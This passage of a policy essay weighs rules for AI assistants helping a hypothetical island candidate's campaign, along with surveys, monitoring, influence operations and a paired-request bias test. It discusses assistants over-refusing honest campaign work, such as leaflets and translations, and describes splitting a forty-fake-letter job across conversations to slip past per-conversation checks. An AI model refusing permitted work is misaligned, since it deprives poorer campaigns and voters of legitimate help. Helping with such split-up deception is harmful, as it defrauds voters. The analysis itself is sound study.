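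A **production rule** also bans making campaign messages in bulk or for particular voters, choosing who gets which message, and talking to voters automatically. OpenAI has such a rule, and advises campaigns to check whether they are building a workflow that produces or adapts messages at scale or automates sending them. Supporters can accept that each honest letter is harmless and still worry about the combined effect of so many. If every candidate sends every voter a fresh argument each day, voters may stop reading any of them, yet the first candidate to stop would be at a disadvantage. An AI company can restrict all its customers at once, and can relax the rule later if the fear proves unfounded.

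A **responsibility rule** allows any honest message as long as a named person delivers it, or reads the final text before it goes out and answers for it. A general promise to stand behind whatever the software sends is not enough. Anthropic already applies a similar rule to subjects such as medicine, credit and employment, but not elections. There, a qualified person must review the AI's recommendation and be able to change it. The responsibility rule restores an old limit on campaigns, the hours volunteers can spare, without prohibiting any argument. It also involves someone who may know whether the candidate believes her own claims, which an assistant cannot find out.

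An **effect rule** keeps the ban on deception and adds caution as the number of votes at stake rises relative to the winning margin. A chatbot would get more scrutiny in a race last decided by seven votes than in one decided by 700. An assistant could help freely with work that changes almost no votes, including most leaflets, and the company could adjust the rule as new experiments came out.

The effect rule has a serious weakness because a good speech is supposed to win votes. If an assistant became more reluctant as an honest argument became more convincing, it would penalise candidates for having a strong case. Likely effect is therefore a poor reason to refuse a request, but it is useful for deciding how carefully to check a doubtful one. For example, an unsupported claim about a rival deserves more checking the night before a close vote than a year earlier.

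### The island candidate's seven requests

| Request | Deception rule | Production rule | Responsibility rule | Effect rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Speech | Help | Help | Help | Help |
| 2. Canvassing script | Help | Help | Help | Help |
| 3. Five leaflets | Help if the promises are consistent | Decline | Help if she reads all five | Help |
| 4. 3,000 letters | Help if honest and signed | Decline | Help only if someone reads each letter | Help if the margin is 120 votes; check closely if it is seven |
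| 5. Texting agent | Help if it identifies itself as AI and stays accurate | Decline | Decline unless a person approves each reply | Depends on how many voters would answer |
| 6. Letters from invented supporters | Decline | Decline | Decline | Decline |
| 7. Message to keep her rival's voters at home | Decline | Decline | Decline | Decline |

The rules agree on four of the seven requests. In the last of these four, any of the rules would let the candidate have an accurate leaflet about her rival's broken promises if she hadn't told the assistant that she wants his supporters to stay at home. OpenAI similarly tells its models to refuse a user who reveals an illegal purpose, even if they would give someone else the same information.

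It is usually lawful to discourage people from voting by honest means, so refusing this request is a judgement, based on the view that a candidate should try to win over voters, not reduce their number. The assistant can offer to write the case against her rival for people who intend to vote. She could get round the refusal by leaving out her purpose next time, but she would then be asking for an ordinary critical leaflet.

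### The five leaflets

Only the production rule blocks the leaflets for fishing crews, parents, pensioners, shopkeepers and new residents. Tailoring with voter-file data seems to add little persuasion, so the better argument for the rule is that a candidate might make incompatible promises to different groups.

An assistant that writes all five leaflets can catch this. Suppose the candidate wants to promise the fishing crews lower harbour fees and tell shopkeepers that harbour money will pay for new street lights. Both could be true if she expects more boats. The assistant should ask what her plan is and then use the same figures in both leaflets.

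Asking about harbour fees is different from asking whether she intends to deceive anyone. OpenAI tells its models never to ask about a user's intent to decide whether to refuse. This is sensible because a dishonest user will give whatever answer gets her the text. The answer to a question about the plan gives the assistant a fact it needs for the draft, and an honest candidate may discover that she has not worked out the policy.

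The assistant should write the leaflets if they carry her name and describe the same policies. Posting all five on her website would answer most of the remaining objections, because her rival and any islander could compare them. The assistant should stop helping if she says she wants to keep one group from seeing what she has promised another, or if she wants to target people who are behind on rent instead of shopkeepers and play on their fear of eviction.

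### The 3,000 letters

With individual letters, unlike the leaflets, the candidate has to decide how much to use what she knows about each voter. A letter could accurately mention that the reader did not vote in the last election, but many people would find that intrusive or even threatening. The deception rule does not cover that harm, which depends on whether the law lets her use the file this way, whether voters agreed to it, and which details the letter includes.

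The responsibility rule is hard to follow here. At a minute each, reading 3,000 letters would take 50 hours. Five volunteers could do it in ten hours each, but they would probably start skimming long before the end. A campaign can solve this by asking the assistant for one main text and a few optional paragraphs, one of which goes in each letter. The candidate can then read everything in ten minutes and honestly take responsibility for all 3,000 letters.

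A good reply to her request might therefore read:

> Here is a letter you can send to all 3,000 voters under your own name. I've also written three short paragraphs that you can add by area: sea-wall repairs for the harbour, the clinic bus for the north end, and the school roof for the streets near the school. Could you check the clinic paragraph? Your notes give two starting dates for the bus. I haven't written a separate letter for each person from the voter file, because the file shows who missed the last election and who seems to live alone, and people may not like seeing that in a letter from a candidate. I can help you merge the names and addresses into this version instead. If you put the letter and all three paragraphs on your website, anyone can see what you've told each part of the island. I could also write a shorter note for volunteers to copy out, sign and send to people they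 know.

The assistant begins its reply with the help and briefly explains what it leaves out, without lecturing the candidate or suggesting that she has bad intentions. She loses little by accepting the offer, since extra personal facts made messages barely more persuasive in Hackenburg and Margetts' experiment.

This reply would still break OpenAI's ban on segmented messages. An assistant following OpenAI's rules could instead offer her a speech on the same subjects, or talking points for her volunteers.

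Consent could change the answer. If 200 islanders had filled in a card asking the candidate to write to them about the clinic, the school or the ferry, sending each of them a letter on the subject they chose would be a courtesy. The assistant could write each letter individually, and 200 letters are few enough for the candidate to read.

### The texting agent

The case for the production rule is strongest against the texting agent, because AI is more persuasive by text than skilled humans are and can repeat the same mistake to everyone who asks.

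The main argument for agents is that campaigns cannot otherwise answer every voter who replies. In *AI Is Changing What Campaigns Should Expect From Voter Outreach* (2026), Andrew Missey, the co-founder of Convos, gives the example of 20,000 replies to 100,000 messages. That 20% reply rate is far above the roughly 1% that his company's agent got in Wisconsin. Even at that higher rate, the island candidate would receive only 600 replies. Her volunteers could answer them in 20 hours, at two minutes each, using drafts from the assistant.

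The responsibility rule is therefore practical on the island, though it would not be for a campaign that had to text a million voters. Each vote is more valuable in a small electorate, but a campaign there also has less need for software that answers without supervision.

Missey also recommends building rapport before asking for anything, because people are much more likely to donate or volunteer after a few friendly exchanges. Canvassers do this too. But a voter who thinks she is getting help with a question about the ferry may not realise that the agent is preparing her for a request. Labelling the agent as AI would not make this clear, so the opening text should also say that the candidate wants her vote.

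The agent should also answer from the candidate's published positions, pass any other question to a person, and stop when a voter asks it to. The campaign should not search the conversations for private worries to use in later messages. If the campaign meets these conditions, an assistant could reasonably help build an agent that answers factual questions. If the agent's job is to change minds, a person should approve each reply, at least until researchers have measured how accurate such agents are in a real election. This is a cautious judgement, and someone who gives more weight to the rights of candidates with no volunteers could fairly reject it.

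### What the public accepts

Americans object most to campaigns using AI to deceive, but many also object to almost every other use. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke, 2024) surveyed 1,199 people in April 2024 about 15 ways that campaigns use AI. Each person rated nine of them on a seven-point scale, so about 720 people rated each use. The table shows the share who thought each use violated campaign norms.

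| Use of AI | Share who saw a norm violation |
|---|---|
| Astroturfing on social media | 70% |
| Deepfakes attacking an opponent | 68% |
| Deceptive automated calls | 64% |
| Automated interactions | 64% |
| Optimising advertisements | 58% |
| Data-driven targeting | 56% |
| Writing | 55% |
| Allocating campaign resources | 48% |

The order broadly supports the deception rule, but the gaps are modest. An assistant that refused everything a majority disliked would have to turn down the speech. Public opinion is more useful for deciding which uses deserve the most caution. Jungherr and colleagues classed automated interactions, such as chatbots, as part of a campaign's ordinary operations, yet people objected to them about as often as to deceptive calls. This is some reason to treat the texting agent more strictly than the leaflets.

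Disapproval does not seem to deter candidates. In a second experiment, with 4,451 people, Jungherr and colleagues had some participants read about deceptive uses of AI by one of the two main parties. Democrats, Republicans and independents who read this rated the party about as favourably as those who had not. Voters reacted against the technology instead. In a separate experiment with 1,985 people, reading about deceptive campaign uses raised support for an immediate halt to developing and using powerful AI from 29% to 38%.

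If voters do not punish deception, a candidate has less reason to avoid it, so the assistant's refusal matters more. But the participants read only short descriptions. A real scandal, with a named candidate and weeks of news coverage, might hurt a party more.

Jungherr and colleagues recommend rules aimed at harmful uses, because they think a blanket ban would discourage useful work and still leave loopholes for bad actors. Titova's proposal to publish every advertisement would also let candidates tailor their messages. Both proposals are closer to the deception rule than to the production rule.

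The public also seems to disagree with AI companies more about politics than about most other subjects. OpenAI asked people to rank a model's possible answers and compared their rankings with those GPT-5 Thinking produced by applying the Model Spec. The two agreed about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered in areas including political content, sexual content and criticism of conspiracy theories.

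### Requests that look harmless one at a time

All the verdicts so far depend on the assistant knowing what the candidate is doing. It usually can't tell who is asking for a letter about the ferry or how many people will receive it.

The effect rule is the hardest to apply without context, because it requires knowing the number of voters, the winning margin and the share of people the campaign will reach. The production rule requires knowing the volume of messages, which is also hard to determine, although there are sometimes clues, such as a blank space for the reader's first name, an uploaded voter file or a request for 500 versions. The deception rule needs less context, but it still fails if the user hides the relevant facts.

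A determined user can also divide a large job into small ones. Suppose someone wants forty letters from invented islanders praising the candidate's ferry plan. He asks for one from a retired nurse who finds writing difficult, then opens a new conversation and asks for one from a young father. An assistant should help a real nurse with such a letter, and it can't tell that this nurse is invented. Only someone who can see all forty requests together can detect the fraud.

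Some limits therefore have to apply to accounts. OpenAI acknowledges in its Model Spec that it handles abuses such as spam mainly through its wider systems, because these abuses depend on how people use a text after the model has written it. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would also address the risk of AI persuasion through its terms of service and by monitoring how people used its models. *OpenAI starts election ‘war room’ to monitor products during midterm races* (Parks, 2026) reports that the company set up the war room in the week before the 2026 midterms to watch for misuse. Anthropic prohibits people from spreading abuse across several accounts to avoid detection.

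An ordinary-looking request can come from a covert operation. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes state media outlets, government propaganda offices and commercial firms that used Claude to run networks of fake accounts and invented news sites. Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026) reports that OpenAI banned accounts linked to China that had drafted posts, comments and cartoons about American tariffs and data centers. Any resident might ask for a cartoon complaining about a data center, but these requests were a problem because of the organisation behind the accounts.

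Monitoring will also catch innocent people, because serious abuse is rare. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that, in a one-week sample of 250,000 conversations, about 0.51% of American conversations concerned elections or voting and about 0.002% broke the company's election rules. That 0.002% is at most about five conversations, so the true rate could be quite different. The figure could also leave out a job like the forty letters, where no single conversation looks wrong.

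At those rates, a million conversations would include about 5,100 on elections, of which 20 would break the rules. If a detection system caught 18 of the 20 and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest (both rates are invented), it would flag about 51 innocent conversations, and roughly three in four flags would be mistaken. One of the wrongly flagged conversations might be with a teacher who had asked for thirty sample letters to a candidate to use in a class exercise.

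How a company responds to a flag therefore matters. *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic began to reserve the right to act when it suspects a violation, where its previous policy had required it to learn of one. The company also added warnings and limits to its list of possible penalties. A mistaken warning does little harm, but a suspension five days before an election could do serious damage, so a company should have a person review the suspension quickly and let the campaign reply.

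The assistant can see more of a campaign when it works as an agent. If the island candidate gives it the voter file and access to her email account, it can count the recipients, compare the versions and see when the messages will go out. It could then notice that she had scheduled the burglary text for the evening of the redundancy notices. An assistant that does more of the campaign's work can fairly take on more responsibility for checking that work.

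### The costs of refusing too much

A refusal hurts a poor campaign more than a rich one. If the assistant declines to write the five leaflets, the island candidate has to write them herself after work, while her richer rival can give the job to his writer. He can also afford a consultant who knows how to run an open-weight model. A rule limiting what the assistant produces, though meant to keep elections fair, could therefore widen the gap between them.

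Candidates who campaign in a minority language could lose even more. Suppose a tenth of the islanders speak a language that the candidate reads badly. OpenAI explicitly allows campaigns to use its tools for translation, but a cautious model might refuse to translate a leaflet for that group because it is also a message for one segment of the electorate. Those voters would then get a leaflet they could not read easily, or none at all. An assistant should treat a faithful translation as the same message as the original, and suggest that a fluent speaker check it before the campaign prints it.

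Broad refusals can also affect people who are not campaigning, as some Claude users complained under Anthropic's old ban on advocacy. A model that has learned to avoid election topics may refuse to help a voter understand a candidate's leaflet or help a resident write to the council.

Some campaigns will move to open-weight models, as the committee behind Dean.Bot planned to. They would then escape the company's monitoring, and might end up with a model that would also write the forty fake letters. Refusing honest work could therefore remove a check on dishonest work. Nobody seems to have measured how many campaigns switch after a refusal, so it is hard to know how strong this argument is. It also doesn't justify helping with deception, since a company that wrote the fake letters to keep a customer would be doing the harm itself.

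### Equal treatment for rival campaigns

An assistant that helps one candidate and refuses her rival the same work is interfering in the election, even if each refusal looks reasonable on its own. The risk is greater because voters consult the same assistants. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that more than 5% of American conversations on Claude.ai on Election Day were about elections or voting. People were much more likely to ask for help deciding how to vote in lower-profile contests, such as judicial races and ballot measures. A biased assistant could write better material for one side and then describe that side more favourably to voters who had few other sources.

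Researchers can look for uneven treatment with a paired-request test:

1. Write several hundred campaign requests, including disputed ones such as segmented leaflets and texting agents.
2. Make two copies of each that differ only in the party, the candidate or the side of the issue. The claims in both copies should be equally accurate and equally harsh.
3. Send every copy in a new conversation, so that one answer cannot influence the next.
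4. Record whether the assistant helped fully, helped partly or refused. Have judges who cannot see the party labels rate the quality of the writing and count the warnings.
5. Check the factual claims in each answer.

Suppose an assistant refuses 12 of 400 requests for one party and 28 of 400 for the other, or 3% against 7%. If it treated the parties alike, a gap that large would appear by chance only about once in a hundred tests. With 50 requests for each party, a gap of two refusals against four could easily be chance. These tests therefore need many requests, especially for a model that rarely refuses.

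The fifth step matters because an assistant can agree to help both sides and still serve one of them badly. In Hause Lin's election experiments, chatbots made more inaccurate claims when arguing for right-leaning candidates, and counting only refusals would not have revealed this.

Before it launches a model, Anthropic runs a related test that compares how thoroughly Claude responds to prompts from across the political spectrum. A model that defended one position at length and the opposing one in a single sentence would score low. Anthropic reports scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and has published the method and prompts so that others can repeat the test. The scores cover political conversations in general, so they do not show whether a Republican and a Democrat who each ask for 3,000 letters get the same answer.

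A company can also apply a rule identically to everyone and still restrict one party more. Republicans spent far more than Democrats on AI-made campaign videos in 2026. If an assistant refused to make any campaign video, it would pass the paired-request test, but the refusals would mostly affect Republicans. This doesn't make the rule unfair, because parties can choose different tactics and some tactics deserve a refusal. But the company should be able to justify the rule by the harm it prevents, and should set it well before an election, when it is harder to predict which party it will restrict more.

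Outsiders need figures to check any of this. Chan proposes that developers report how well their models follow published rules. This could extend to campaign work, with separate refusal rates by party, language and type of request. Anthropic has invited three outside organisations, including the Foundation for American Innovation and the Collective Intelligence Project, to take part in a broader review of how its models handle free expression and political conversations. A paired-request test on campaign work would fit into such a review, and would be more convincing if the outside organisations wrote the requests and kept them secret until the test was over.
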